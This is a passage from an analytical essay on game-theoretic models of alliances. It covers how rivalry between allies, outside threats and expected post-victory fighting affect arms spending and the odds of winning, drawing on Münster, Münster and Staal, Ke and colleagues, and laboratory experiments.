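With two blocs and *a* = 1, the allies' external arms fall from 0.250 to 0.167. The adversary cuts its arms by the same amount, so the allies' odds don't worsen as they normally would. The adversary arms only to capture output, and the blocs' rivalry lowers total output from 0.500 to 0.333. Each extra gun therefore captures less, but the adversary still gives up the same amount of butter for it.

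The adversary also loses from the allies' quarrel, because it now gets half of a smaller pool, 0.167 instead of 0.250. It would prefer the allies to trust each other, as it would in Niou and Zeigler's model, where arms are dual-use. This surprising result holds because the adversary in both models wants only butter, including the butter its enemies make.

The blocs would do better with no alliance. In the three-way fight with dual-use arms, output is also 0.333, but the adversary gets only a third of it, and each bloc expects 0.111, compared with 0.083 as allies with separate arms. Münster also finds that, whenever the two contests are equally sharp, members of the larger group would rather fight everyone in one contest than fight in two layers. The comparison slightly favors the three-way fight, which assumes weapons that work against anyone. Blocs whose internal arms are useless against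 the adversary cannot reach 0.111 just by ending the alliance.

High decisiveness can also hide a loss from rivalry. When b is 3, a united alliance wins about 58 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, because the adversary runs out of resources. Against two rival blocs with a at 1, the adversary needs only 90 percent of its resources to match their external arms, so the odds are even. Rivalry has lowered the allies' chance of winning by 8 percentage points, even though the adversary has adjusted fully. Divided allies have a better than even chance only when b exceeds 4, compared with 2 for a united alliance.

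The even odds come from the paradox of power, which other two-level models do not always reproduce. In Cruz and Torrens (2019), *The paradox of power revisited*, the paradox holds for internal conflict but not for external conflict. Bakshi and Dasgupta, in *Internal v. External Rent-seeking with In-group Inequality and Public Good Provision*, find that it can fail in both. In their model, two communities, each with a rich, a middling and a poor member, compete over a fixed sum. Members of each community also contribute voluntarily to a shared good, such as a religious institution. Taking money from a rich neighbour reduces what that neighbour contributes, whereas taking it from the other community does not. As the less rich members become better off and value the shared good more, they shift from taking from their neighbours to taking from the other community. Better-endowed communities therefore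 do better against outsiders. Allies who depend on each other's contributions to a shared good might behave the same way, and a larger alliance could then expect better than even odds.

### An adversary that does not disarm

An adversary may have armed before its enemies began to quarrel, or it may want to win for reasons other than taking their butter. In either case, it would have no reason to cut its arms when they cut theirs. Suppose its arms stay at 1/4, the level it would choose against a united alliance, while two blocs choose theirs freely, with a and b both equal to 1.

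The blocs' conditions are the same as before. Their internal arms equal Q, so Q = 3/4 − E − Q, or 2Q = 3/4 − E. The condition for external arms becomes E(E + 1/4) = Q/4. Combining the two gives

8E² + 3E = 3/4

so E is about 0.172. The allies' odds are 0.172 / (0.172 + 0.250), or 41 percent. Internal arms take 43 percent of their resources, external arms 26 percent and production 31 percent, so they still produce something, as does the adversary.

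Only about a quarter of the spending on internal arms comes out of the common defence, and the rest comes out of butter. The odds therefore fall by just 9 points, even though the allies spend more than two fifths of their resources on arming against each other. With three blocs the odds fall to 35 percent, and with two blocs and a = 0.1 they barely fall, to 49 percent. Production stays above zero in all of these cases.

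These external arms and odds are almost the same as those of the peaceful but free-riding alliance described earlier, which spends nothing on rivalry.

The adversary even expects slightly more butter if it keeps its arms at 1/4 (0.172) than if it cuts them in step with the allies (0.167). If it could commit in advance to a level of arms, and the blocs knew this, its best choice would be about 0.243, close to the 1/4 it already holds. So the even odds also depend on the adversary being unable to make such a commitment, or not thinking of it.

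China in the 1930s looks more like the case with fixed arms. Dasgupta and Gupta (2024), in *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests*, recount how a Japanese force blew up a stretch of railway near Mukden in September 1931 and took over large parts of Manchuria within days. The Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek told the local general, whose troops substantially outnumbered the Japanese, not to fight back. For six years, Chiang followed the maxim "First internal pacification, then external resistance" and fought the Communists while Japan made repeated incursions. Nothing in this account suggests that Japan armed less because China's internal war had left less to conquer. One case doesn't show how adversaries generally respond, but 41 percent is the safer figure for an alliance planning its defence.

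### When the prize is fixed

Münster's group cohesion effect disappears if the parties fight over something that already exists, such as land or mineral revenue. In this version of the model, players have no limited budget to divide. They buy arms of either kind at a constant price and compete for a prize of given value. With equal groups, each player spends the following fractions of the prize:

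internal arms = aγ(n − J) / n²

external arms = bδ(J − 1) / n²

Neither b nor δ appears in the first formula. Making the external contest more decisive raises external arms but does not change internal arms.

When the prize is produced rather than fixed, internal arms are proportional to Q, the amount there is to divide. A sharper external contest pulls resources out of production, which shrinks Q and makes arming against a partner less worthwhile. A fixed prize stays the same size however much the parties spend on fighting. Since the groups are equal, they raise their external arms together, and each group's chance of winning also stays the same. A member therefore has as much to gain from its partners as before.

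If the sides are unequal, their odds of winning can change, and internal arms change with those odds. In Dasgupta and Gupta's model, which has a fixed prize and decisiveness of 1 in both contests, k allies spend a fraction (k − 1)/k of their expected prize on fighting each other. An outside threat that lowers their chance of winning therefore reduces infighting, but only because it lowers their expected prize.

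The allies' odds against a single opponent are also much worse in this version. Dasgupta and Gupta find that k allies who fight both contests at once win with probability 1/(k + 1), which is a third for two allies and a quarter for three. Two allies together spend a ninth of the prize on arms against the opponent and a sixth on arms against each other, while the opponent spends two ninths. Each ally expects a net gain of 1/36 of the prize, compared with 1/9 in a simple three-way fight.

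The alliance wins only a third of the time, entirely because the allies free-ride on each other. Each ally expects half of anything the alliance wins but must supply all the resources for its own external arms. Two allies who had agreed to split the prize equally, and had no internal arms, would face the same incentives, buy the same external arms and have the same odds of winning. Rivalry between the allies therefore doesn't change the odds, but it reduces their combined net gain from 22 percent of the prize to less than 6 percent.

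Hausken (2012), in *On the inappropriateness of collective rent seeking analysis*, argues that fixed-prize models produce an unrealistically high ratio of internal to external fighting and that models with production do better. Münster's formulas do not support this. With equal groups, the ratio is aγ(n − J) to bδ(J − 1) in both the fixed-prize and production versions, so a fixed prize alone does not inflate it, and something else in Hausken's set-up must be the cause. The choice between the two versions is better based on what the parties are fighting over. If that is mainly existing territory, Münster's model gives no reason to expect an outside threat to reduce conflict between the allies.

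The result for allies of unequal strength also depends on the version of the model. Choi, Chowdhury and Kim (2014), in *Group Contests with Internal Conflict and Power Asymmetry*, use a fixed prize and make one member's internal arms less effective than the other's. Both members then buy the same amount of internal arms, and they buy less the more unequal their strength is. By the paper's formulas, with decisiveness set to 1, evenly matched allies together spend half of their expected prize on internal arms. If the weaker ally's arms are a quarter as effective as the stronger's, they spend 32 percent.

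When output is produced, having a dominant ally no longer reduces the total arms used in the rivalry within the alliance. Adding the same handicap to the conditions for two blocs leaves their combined internal arms at aQ, however much they differ in strength, but the weaker bloc buys more of them. When a is 1 and the weaker bloc's arms are a quarter as effective as its partner's, it buys twice as many and still gets only a third of what the alliance wins.

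Choi and colleagues also give a reason why the alliance with more infighting may be stronger. If neither member's contribution to the common defence can easily replace the other's, an evenly matched alliance puts more effort into the external contest, because its weaker member expects a larger share of the winnings and so has more reason to contribute. The even shares produce both the additional effort and the heavier infighting.

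### Which arms are separate

Münster briefly justifies treating the contests separately by noting that people usually fight outsiders and insiders with different instruments. A footnote compares the two contests to chess and backgammon, in which luck plays very different roles. The argument is persuasive for lobbying and for departments competing inside a firm, which are among the cases the paper is meant to cover. A manager who flatters the department head does not help the department against its rivals. The argument is weaker for armed groups, whose rifles work against both outsiders and insiders. Tito's Partisans in Yugoslavia, for example, fought the German army and the Serbian Chetniks at the same time during the Second World War.

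But forces that could fight either the ally or the enemy can't be in two places at once. The troops that Chiang sent against the Communists' stronghold in Jiangxi could have fought the Japanese, but did not while they were there. Whether arms are separate or dual-use depends on what they can do, where they are and what their orders are. Fortifications facing a partner are separate for as long as they stand. Agents who watch the partner's government and garrisons that guard against a coup by the partner's friends are mostly separate too. Aircraft and long-range missiles are close to fully dual-use, because their owner can redirect them in hours. An army is somewhere in between, because it deters a partner only while some of it stays at home or near the partner's border, and that part is missing from the front.

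Münster's conditions can be extended to these intermediate cases. Suppose each unit of internal arms also counts as a fraction f of a unit against the adversary. With two blocs, an adversary that adjusts, and a and b at 1, output is 0.333 whatever the value of f. Until f reaches one third, total arms and the odds also stay the same, and the blocs just buy fewer weapons meant only for the adversary. Above one third, they buy no such weapons and their odds rise, to 56 percent when f is one half and 67 percent when it is 1, the same as in the three-way fight.

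Internal arms that are only slightly useful against the adversary are therefore no better for the alliance than useless ones. The recorded share of resources spent on the rivalry would also be a misleading measure of the harm, because as f goes from zero to one third, internal arms rise from 50 to 75 percent of the allies' resources while their odds and output stay the same. To judge how much a rivalry harms the common defence, it would be more useful to know how quickly the allies could turn the arms they hold against each other towards the adversary, and whether they would trust each other enough to do it.

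## Whether an outside threat quiets the rivalry

In Münster's model, a more decisive outside contest makes allies arm less against each other, which is known as the group cohesion effect. Münster and Staal (2011) find a much stronger version in *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*. The title comes from the sociologist William Sumner, who wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside". In their model, groups spend so much on fighting each other that their members do not fight among themselves at all. When fear of infighting drives this spending, though, the members are no better off, because they lose as much to the outside conflict as they would have lost to infighting.

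### Groups decide first, members second

The model has n identical players in G groups of m members, and each player has one unit of resources. Each group first decides collectively how much every member must put into the contest with the other groups. After seeing all the groups' decisions, each member divides the remainder between production and fighting fellow members. As in Münster's model, all output goes into a common pool, and arms for one contest are useless in the other.

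Both contests use the logistic form, a version of Hirshleifer's difference form, which makes peace possible because an unarmed party keeps something. If member i has internal arms xᵢ, that member's share of what the group wins is

exp(axᵢ) / [exp(ax₁) + … + exp(axₘ)]

where a is the decisiveness of the internal contest. The same formula, with decisiveness b and each group's total external arms, divides the pool between the groups. If a is 1 and there are two members, a lead of half a unit is worth 62 percent of the winnings, whether the arms are 0.5 against 0 or 0.9 against 0.4. (Values of a and b here are not comparable with those in the ratio form.)

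Suppose all the members of a group hold equal internal arms. One more unit raises a member's share at the proportional rate a(m − 1)/m, however many arms they already have. It also takes a unit out of production. If output simply equals the resources that go into production, this costs everyone a fraction 1/Q of the pool, where Q is total output. Members therefore fight each other only if

a(m − 1)/m > 1/Q

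When the pool is large, a unit of butter is a small share of it, so the players have more reason to fight over the pool. As they divert resources to fighting, the pool shrinks and each remaining unit of butter becomes a larger share of it. They stop when the pool, Q, has fallen to m / [a(m − 1)]. Münster and Staal allow for other production functions, but in all of them the proportional loss from diverting resources grows as output shrinks.

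The outcome depends on which of three numbers is largest. The first is 1/n, the proportional loss from diverting the first unit when everyone is still producing. The second is a(m − 1)/m, the gain from arming against fellow members. The third is b(G − 1)/G, a group's gain from arming against the other groups.

- If 1/n is largest, nobody arms at all.
- If a(m − 1)/m is largest, internal insecurity drives the conflict. The groups arm against each other until their members no longer have a reason to fight internally, and then stop.
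- If b(G − 1)/G is largest, the outside contest drives the conflict. The groups arm until another unit would cost them more output than it would win, and by then the pool is too small for infighting to pay.

In equilibrium, members never fight internally. If they did, output would be at the level where infighting stops being worthwhile, and any additional resources would go into more infighting. If one group then made its members put slightly more into the outside contest, infighting would fall by the same amount and output would not change. That group would get a larger share of the same pool, so it would want to make the change as long as any infighting remained.

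### Four players in two groups

In an example with two groups of two players, a is 1 and b is 0.5. If members could not take from each other, neither group would arm, and each player would have one unit of butter. But the gain from arming against a fellow member is 1/2, and the loss from diverting the first unit is only 1/4. With no outside conflict, the players would fight internally until output fell from 4 to 2. Each would spend half a unit on internal arms and be left with half a unit of butter.

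One group can do better by putting those half-units into the outside contest. Total output stays at 2, and the group now gets 62 percent of it, or 0.62 for each member. The other group has the same incentive, and once it does the same, the shares are equal again. Each group now spends half its resources on the outside contest, nobody fights within a group, and each player still ends up with half a unit.

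The rivalry share is zero in this outcome because the groups have no internal arms, yet they have lost half of their output because of rivalry. An observer who measured rivalry only by the arms that allies aim at each other would conclude that the groups were perfectly united.

If a rises to 2, each group spends three quarters of its resources on the outside conflict, and each player's butter falls to a quarter of a unit. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 changes nothing. The size of the external effort therefore reflects how insecure members are within their own group, and is a poor measure of how much they could win from outsiders. *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal 2005), an earlier version of the work, shows that an equilibrium of this kind exists even when b is zero and external arms win nothing.

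Münster and Staal model diversionary war, in which leaders seek conflict abroad to prevent it at home. As an example, they cite a historian's account of the seventh-century Arab conquests, according to which the leadership had to direct the Bedouin against the Roman and Sasanian empires to avoid an implosion. The historian Geoffrey Blainey objected to the theory of diversionary war on the grounds that a government could use the same resources to crush its opponents at home. In the model, spending them abroad is better for the group because it reduces infighting and also captures some of the outsiders' output. By the same logic, an alliance might keep up a more intense confrontation than the adversary's behaviour justifies in order to preserve its own unity.

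The historical evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. In their 2005 version, Münster and Staal acknowledge that quantitative studies of diversionary war had produced mixed findings. They also suggest that the end of the Cold War contributed to the wars in the Balkans, Chechnya, Georgia and Moldova by reducing both the gains from outside conflict and the former Eastern Bloc's ability to commit to it. The collapse of the Soviet and Yugoslav states could explain those wars at least as well. One of their own examples also shows that serious infighting can continue during a war with outsiders. In May 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, Anarchists, Trotskyists and Communists on the Republican side fought each other in Barcelona, leaving several hundred dead. A month earlier, two wings of the Falange, on the Nationalist side, had fought gun battles in Salamanca.

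### When nobody can enforce contributions

A group in this model can make its members contribute to the outside conflict, but an alliance of sovereign states usually cannot. Münster and Staal therefore solve a second version, in which each player decides how much to contribute and everyone sees the contributions before choosing internal arms. For moderate values of a, the outcome is the same. A member who holds back has more left for the second stage, but all the players then fight internally, by equal amounts, until output falls to what it would otherwise have been. The member who held back gains nothing within the group, and the group loses some of its share of the pool.

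In the four-player example, this reasoning is guaranteed to work until a reaches 2.5, when the players put 80 percent of their resources into the outside conflict. Beyond that, it starts to fail because the others have too little left to match the defector's internal arms. With b at 0.5, a member who contributes nothing roughly breaks even when a is 3. When a is 10, the equilibrium would require everyone to contribute 95 percent, and a member who contributed nothing could get about five times as much butter as one who complied. Infighting therefore returns when members are very insecure and the group cannot enforce contributions.

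Sovereign allies nearly always meet the second condition, so whether a threat keeps peace between them depends on how much each could take from the other and on the timing of their choices. In the 2005 version, Münster and Staal have players choose production, internal arms and external arms all at once. Except in a knife-edge case, the players then fight either only outsiders or only each other. In the four-player example they fight only each other, putting half of their resources into internal arms and nothing into external arms, and end up with the same half-unit of butter as before. An alliance might therefore look completely united if its members can see each other's contributions and cannot take them back, but might leave the front undefended if they cannot see them.

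In this model, external arms keep the peace because the resources spent on them cannot be recovered. Real contributions are often reversible, since an army at the front can come home. If the arms were dual-use, spending more on the common defence would also give each ally more to use against its partner. Sovereign states also keep most of their civilian output instead of pooling it, which restores the ordinary incentive to free-ride.

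*Shadow of conflict* (Gross, De Dreu and Reddmann, 2022) reports an experiment that suggests two further difficulties with enforcement. The experimenters divided 240 people into groups of four. In two thirds of the groups, two members first spent several rounds attacking the other two, and in half of these conflict groups the experimenters then hid who had attacked whom. In every group, all four members could then contribute to a common fund and pay to punish each other. Where people still knew who had attacked whom, contributions were not significantly lower than in groups with no conflict. But members punished free-riding less harshly and did not respond to punishment from former attackers, which left the groups poorer. Cooperation was higher in the conflict groups where the attackers' identities were hidden. Allies who used to be enemies might therefore find it hardest to enforce contributions,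 even though they are the most likely to need enforcement.

The other difficulty is that enforcement within groups can lead them to waste more resources on fighting each other. Brandts reports in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* that, by the end of the experiment, competing groups had lost 257 percent of the amount that theory predicted. When members could punish each other for contributing too little, the losses reached 869 percent.

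### Two blocs facing one adversary

Münster and Staal assume that the groups are of equal size, which excludes an alliance of two blocs against a single adversary. Their conditions can be adapted to that case. Suppose that the two blocs and the adversary each have one unit of resources, that a is 1 and b is 0.5, and that the allies decide jointly on their external arms. If the blocs could not take from each other, neither side would arm, and total output would be 3. If they could, and neither side armed against the other, the fight between the blocs would reduce total output to 2.

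In equilibrium the allies again have no internal arms, and output is again 2. The missing unit goes into the contest between the alliance and the adversary, but the model does not determine which side spends it, because either side's external arms shrink the pool and so make infighting less attractive. The allies are at peace with each other however the unit is split, but their chance of winning is 62 percent if they spend all of it, 50 percent if each side spends half, and only 38 percent if the adversary spends all of it.

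All of these are equilibria, and an adversary that could arm first would choose the one that gives the allies a 38 percent chance of winning. The threat has ended the allies' infighting but has not improved their position, since as one united player they would have had an even chance of winning and 50 percent more butter to divide. Peace within an alliance therefore does not reliably show how well it will do against its adversary.

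### Experiments on threatened groups

Psychologists and economists have tested the group cohesion effect mainly by asking whether people contribute more to their group when it faces a rival. Weisel and Zultan, in *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, ran a typical experiment with 444 participants in groups of three. Each person had 140 units of money and could pay 50 to give every member of the group 30. A contributor therefore lost 20, while the group gained 40. In the conflict version, each contribution also took 30 from every member of a rival group. Each person in that version ended up with 90 if everybody contributed and 140 if nobody did.

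People contribute more in the conflict version, even though it is the one in which contributions are wasteful overall. Weisel and Zultan's (2021) review of this research, *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, reports that contribution rates in the original 1994 experiment were 54.7 percent with a rival group and 27.2 percent without one, and that several later studies replicated the difference. In their own experiment, which used the same style of instructions, the effect was small overall. It was large among people who cared more about others' payoffs, whose contribution rates were 55 percent with a rival group and 33 percent without one.

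Conflict seems to change people's behaviour mainly because they feel threatened, not because they want to hurt the rival. Weisel and Zultan also paired groups so that only one could harm the other. Conflict changed behaviour only in the group that could be harmed.

An adversary is unlikely to threaten every ally equally, so it matters whether a threat also increases cooperation by allies who are safe. Theelen and Böhm (2021), in *The conflict-cooperation effect persists under intragroup payoff asymmetry*, tested this in two studies. In the first, outsiders threatened all members of a group equally, and cooperation rose, as in earlier research. In the second, outsiders threatened only some members, and cooperation rose among both the threatened "victims" and the unthreatened "helpers". Feeling close to the rest of the group accounted for part of the effect, especially among more selfish participants.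 This is encouraging for alliances, but the helpers risked only a few euros, while a state that defends an ally may risk war.

An outside rival can make partners somewhat more cooperative even when nothing is at stake. In *Unity Through Rivalry*, Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen had 94 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and told about half of them that they were competing with another pair for a win that carried no money. People with a rival were more willing to start cooperating, with a cooperation rate of 55 percent in the first round of each game, against 39 percent for those without one. The effect was weaker over all rounds, where the rates were 36 and 31 percent. That difference was not statistically significant, though it had widened to about 10 points by the last quarter of the experiment.

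These games measure free-riding more than rivalry, because the players have no way to arm against their partners. *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation* (Barclay and Benard, 2020) comes closer to measuring rivalry. In the experiment, 120 people played in groups of three for 20 rounds. In every round the group might fail and lose its earnings, and contributions reduced that risk. One member had a higher income than the other two, but lost this position after keeping less money than the other two combined. Contributing to the common defence therefore made this member easier to displace, much as sending troops to the front exposes a state to its ally.

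Half of the groups read that the danger came from rival firms, and half that it came from an uncertain economy. The incentives were identical, and the two sets of instructions differed in less than 6 percent of their words, yet people cooperated more when they were told the danger came from rivals. Players could also pay to make the danger look greater or smaller to the others than it was. High-ranking members exaggerated the threat from rivals more than low-ranking members did. Three earlier studies in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (Barclay and Benard, 2013) found that such exaggeration was a cost-effective way for privileged members to get cooperation and keep their position.

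This is diversionary war on a small scale. The leading ally has the most to gain from a frightening adversary, so its partners have some reason to discount its warnings, even true ones.

### Threats that divide

The same threat can have the opposite effect if people see it as aimed at them individually. In half of their sessions, Weisel and Zultan left the payoffs unchanged but described what each contribution did to each person, instead of comparing the two groups' totals. With this description, conflict reduced contributions from 61 to 31 percent. In another of their experiments, people divided ten tokens between themselves and the conflict. They gave the conflict 48 percent when the threat was to the group and 38 percent when it was to individuals. People who discussed defending the group tended to cooperate more in the group version and less in the individual version.

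Their review finds a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Support for the American president rose after the attacks of September 11th, but people with personal ties to the victims were less likely to support him. Local firms spent more on charity after small disasters and less after major ones. After a cyclone, people who had met victims were more generous in experimental games, while people who had lost property were less generous. These correlations have many possible explanations, but the experiments make it plausible that direct harm leads people to focus on protecting themselves. If so, an alliance would be most cohesive while the adversary is alarming but has not yet hurt anyone badly.

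Other results cast doubt on whether conflict reliably improves cooperation. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, measured donations to schools and the return of lost letters among Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. Conflict was associated with less help for the other community, but they found no evidence that it affected help within one's own. Socio-economic status mattered more. Tan and Bolle (2023), in *Intragroup punishment and intergroup conflict aversion weaken intragroup cooperation*, found that people in repeated laboratory games cooperated less with their partners when cooperation hurt a rival group. People might not show that reluctance toward an adversary they regard as purely dangerous.

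Theory also gives no general reason to expect unity. A common explanation for why a threat would unite allies, which De Jaegher (2021) traces through the literature in *Common-Enemy Effects*, is that it makes each member's effort more critical to the outcome. But the argument depends on how the efforts combine. De Jaegher (2017), in *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, finds that adversity discourages cooperation when cooperating requires little sacrifice and the defenders' efforts are strongly complementary, meaning that one is of little use without the other. If the enemy adapts, a threat encourages cooperation only when the efforts are hardly complementary.

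The enemy's method of attack can reverse this. *Threat of sabotage as a driver of collective action* (De Jaegher 2022) models an adversary that does best by sabotaging whichever contribution is smallest. Each contributor then has so much to lose by falling behind that everyone keeps their effort high, and if the efforts are complementary enough, the contributors are better off with the adversary than without it. An enemy that attacks the connections between allies is more dangerous to their unity. *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher 2023) shows that the prospect of such attacks can encourage players to form an efficient network, but can also make the network disintegrate.

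Nearly all of these models and experiments assume that the members of a group want the same outcome in the outside conflict. *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* (2020) drops that assumption and lets a country's government and its opposition each decide whether to support or oppose a foreign threat. It contrasts this with earlier work in which everyone loses equally from a war, including a model where a bigger threat always makes rebellion less likely. Münster and Staal also assume equal losses, since every member of a losing group gets a smaller share of the pool. Two blocs that expect to suffer equally if the adversary wins have a common interest in stopping it, but a bloc has much less reason to put the rivalry aside if it expects the adversary to treat it better than its partner would.

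## Holding back for the fight after victory

A common enemy can hold allies together only until they have beaten it. The members of both Roman triumvirates turned on each other soon after taking power together. In January 1941, almost a year before the United States entered the Second World War, American officers preparing for talks with Britain had instructions that included this warning: "Never absent from British minds are their postwar interests, commercial and military." Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, quote the warning and ask how expecting conflict after victory affects the war effort.

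An ally that expects a costly fight with its partner after victory has less to gain from winning, so it has less reason to spend on the war. In the simplest model of this effect, the expected fight cuts the allies' chance of winning from one third to one fifth. Dual-use arms have the opposite effect. Which effect occurs depends on when the allies buy their arms and whether the arms outlast the first fight.

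### What victory is worth

Suppose two allies and an adversary compete for a fixed prize worth 1, such as a territory. Each party pays for its own arms and has no budget limit, and decisiveness is 1. E is the allies' combined external arms, F is the adversary's arms, and w is what victory is worth to each ally. One more unit of arms raises the allies' odds by F/(E + F)² and the adversary's by E/(E + F)². Each party buys arms until this improvement, multiplied by the value of victory, equals the unit's cost of 1:

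w × F / (E + F)² = 1 for each ally, and E / (E + F)² = 1 for the adversary

Together these give E/F = w, so the allies' odds are w/(1 + w).

If the allies act as one player, victory is worth 1 to them and they have a 50 percent chance of winning. If each decides alone how much to contribute and they will split the prize peacefully, victory is worth 1/2 to each, and free-riding lowers their chance to 33 percent. If they will instead fight over the prize, each will spend 1/4 on that fight and have an even chance of winning it. Victory over the enemy is then worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each, and their chance of achieving it falls to 20 percent.

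In the last case, the allies spend 0.04 on external arms. If they win, which happens one time in five, they also spend 0.50 on fighting each other. Their expected spending on fighting each other is therefore 0.10, about 71 percent of their total expected spending of 0.14.

The adversary benefits greatly when the allies hold back. Its expected net gain (its expected winnings minus the cost of its arms) is 0.25 against united allies, 0.44 against allies who free-ride and 0.64 against allies who will fight each other. The adversary in this model would therefore gain by making its enemies suspicious of each other, whereas in the models of Niou and Zeigler and of Münster it prefers them to trust each other.

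Allies hold back much less for a later quarrel over the spoils when they are fighting mainly to survive. Suppose each ally would lose 1 in a defeat, as much as the whole prize is worth, in addition to the prize itself. Victory would then be worth 1.5 to an ally expecting peace and 1.25 to one expecting a fight, and the allies' chances of winning would be 60 and 56 percent, respectively.

The effect also nearly disappears in the guns-and-butter example with equal thirds. When the allies keep their own output and peacefully split the adversary's, their chance of winning is 41 percent. If they will fight over the adversary's output and use up half of it, their chance falls by only one percentage point, because most of what they are defending is their own output.

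If the allies will fight over everything, including their own butter, their odds of victory rise to 50 percent. Each has little reason to save butter, because the later fight will consume half of it and the partner will get half of the rest. But each ally then expects to end up with only 0.063, compared with 0.121 under peaceful sharing. The large fall from 33 to 20 percent therefore occurs only if the prize makes up most of what the allies stand to gain and their arms are made from resources that would otherwise be safe from the later fight.

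### Whether arms outlast the first fight

The fixed-prize example assumes that the allies buy new arms after beating the adversary. Other assumptions about timing lead to very different results, even with the same prize and decisiveness.

| Arms for the fight between the allies | Allies' odds | Arms used against the adversary | Expected cost of additional arms against each other | Allies' combined net gain | Adversary's net gain |
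|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the allies act as one | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| None, because they split the prize equally | 33% | 0.111 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| New arms, bought after victory | 20% | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.640 |
| Separate arms, bought at the start | 33% | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.444 |
| The same arms in both fights | 67% | 0.444 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.111 |

Dasgupta and Gupta consider the case where allies buy separate arms for use against each other at the start, and find that this rivalry doesn't change their chance of beating the common enemy. Victory brings no further expense, because the allies have already paid for these arms. But they waste more on them than if they bought them after victory, because they pay for them even when they lose to the enemy and never use them. Waiting saves the allies some money but lowers their chance of victory by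 13 percentage points.

When the same arms serve in both fights, an ally with arms x wins the first fight with probability E/(E + F) and the second with probability x/E. Its chance of winning both is x/(E + F), just as in an open three-way contest. Each unit of arms raises the ally's chances in both fights, so the prospect of a later fight is a reason to arm more.

This holds only if the allies cannot rearm between the fights. If they can, arms that survive the first fight only reduce what they must spend later. Allies who arm equally then have a 29 percent chance of winning, although other outcomes are possible. They again hold back, because whoever wins the first fight must still pay for most of the second. Dual-use arms therefore strengthen the common defence most when the second fight would come too soon for either ally to build new forces.

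Under the ratio form, even heavy losses in the first fight don't affect the second if both allies lose the same fraction of their arms, because only the ratio between their remaining arms counts. But if one ally does most of the fighting, it may win the war and be left too weak to resist its partner. Ke and colleagues quote an account of the Second World War according to which the Russians felt that the Western Allies had delayed a second front to leave them with the casualties. An ally with such fears has reason to keep its best units away from the front. Those units could fight either opponent, but while held in reserve they contribute no more to the common defence than separate arms would.

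### The alliance formation puzzle

These results raise the question of why anybody forms alliances, which economists call the alliance formation puzzle. In an open three-way fight for the prize, each party expects a net gain of 0.111. Two parties who ally and share peacefully expect 0.222 between them, the same total as without the alliance. Boudreau and Sanders point out in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements* that this alliance also doubles the third party's chance of winning and quadruples its net gain. Two parties who ally and later fight each other expect only 0.03 each.

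Joan Esteban and József Sákovics established a strong version of it in *Olson vs. Coase* (2003). In their three-party model, no two parties want to ally, even though each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, which should favour allies because they can divide the work. If costs rise this way in the fixed-prize example (half the square of a party's arms), allies who act as one have a 59 percent chance of beating the enemy, compared with 50 percent for those who will share the prize peacefully and 46 percent for those who will fight over it. The allies hold back far less than before. But each still expects a net payoff of only 0.151 if they will fight and 0.219 if they will share, against 0.222 with no alliance. When they will fight, spending on fighting each other still makes up about 71 percent of the allies' expected fighting costs.

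In an earlier model, from *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) gives each of three parties a fixed stock of arms, so none can free-ride or hold back. Two of them can combine their stocks against the third and, if they win, use the same stocks against each other. Whether they ally depends only on whether fighting together is more effective than fighting separately. An alliance forms only if combining arms brings increasing returns, which in the ratio form means a decisiveness above 1. At exactly 1, allying makes no difference to their chances. At a decisiveness of 2, three equally armed parties each have a one-in-three chance of winning an open fight. If two of them ally, they have an 80 percent chance of beating the third, which gives each ally a 40 percent chance of winning everything.

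In Skaperdas's model, the weaker parties tend to ally against the strongest. In an example from Bloch's survey, three parties have arms of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and decisiveness is 2. The strongest party wins an open fight 55 percent of the time. If the other two combine, its chance falls to 42 percent, while the second party's rises from 38 to 50 percent and the weakest party's from 6 to 8 percent. The second party gains most because it can easily defeat its partner afterwards. The weakest also gains by joining, though it will probably end up under the second party's control.

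Free-riding can make alliances worthwhile if everyone does it. In *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, Garfinkel (2004) divides identical people into alliances that compete for a resource. The winners use the resource to produce goods and then fight each other over them. Members buy separate arms for each fight, as in the example with 20 percent odds, but here the members of every alliance are future rivals who hold back in the first fight. By Garfinkel's formulas, four people fighting alone waste 75 percent of the resource's value, while two pairs waste 62.5 percent. Each person's expected net gain rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 percent of the resource's value.

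Such alliances survive only if their members think ahead. A person who left one of the two pairs could expect 0.25 if the other pair stayed together, because that pair's members would have too little to gain from joining the fight. But Bloch explains that a departure would lead the remaining alliances to dissolve too, leaving that person with 0.0625. Garfinkel also finds, in *On The Stability Of Group Formation* (2004), that better ways of managing internal conflict make larger groups possible. None of this helps much against a unified adversary, which does not free-ride or save its strength for a later fight of its own, so the allies' restraint mostly benefits their opponent.

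Another proposed solution is that allies contribute different things. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) treats allies' efforts as complementary, so that two contributions are worth more together than their sum. Members prefer to leave and fight alone if efforts are too easily substituted. If efforts are too complementary, everyone joins the same alliance, so there is no outside enemy and the members fight one another. At intermediate levels of complementarity, two alliances of similar size can form, and their members do better than they would alone.

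Against a unified adversary, an alliance whose members will later fight over the prize benefits them only if their contributions are highly complementary. Applied to the fixed-prize example, Konishi and Pan's formula implies that equal contributions from both members must count for more than ten times as much as either contribution alone. That might be true if one member has the only navy and the other the only army, but it is a lot to expect of two similar states.

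Budget limits offer another explanation. Bloch describes a model by Konrad and Kovenock in which the highest spender always wins and one party can outspend either of the other two but not both together. Without an alliance, the two weaker parties expect to gain nothing. If they pool their efforts, they can expect a gain for some budgets, even though they will fight each other afterwards. Their limited budgets also prevent them from wasting the whole prize in that fight.

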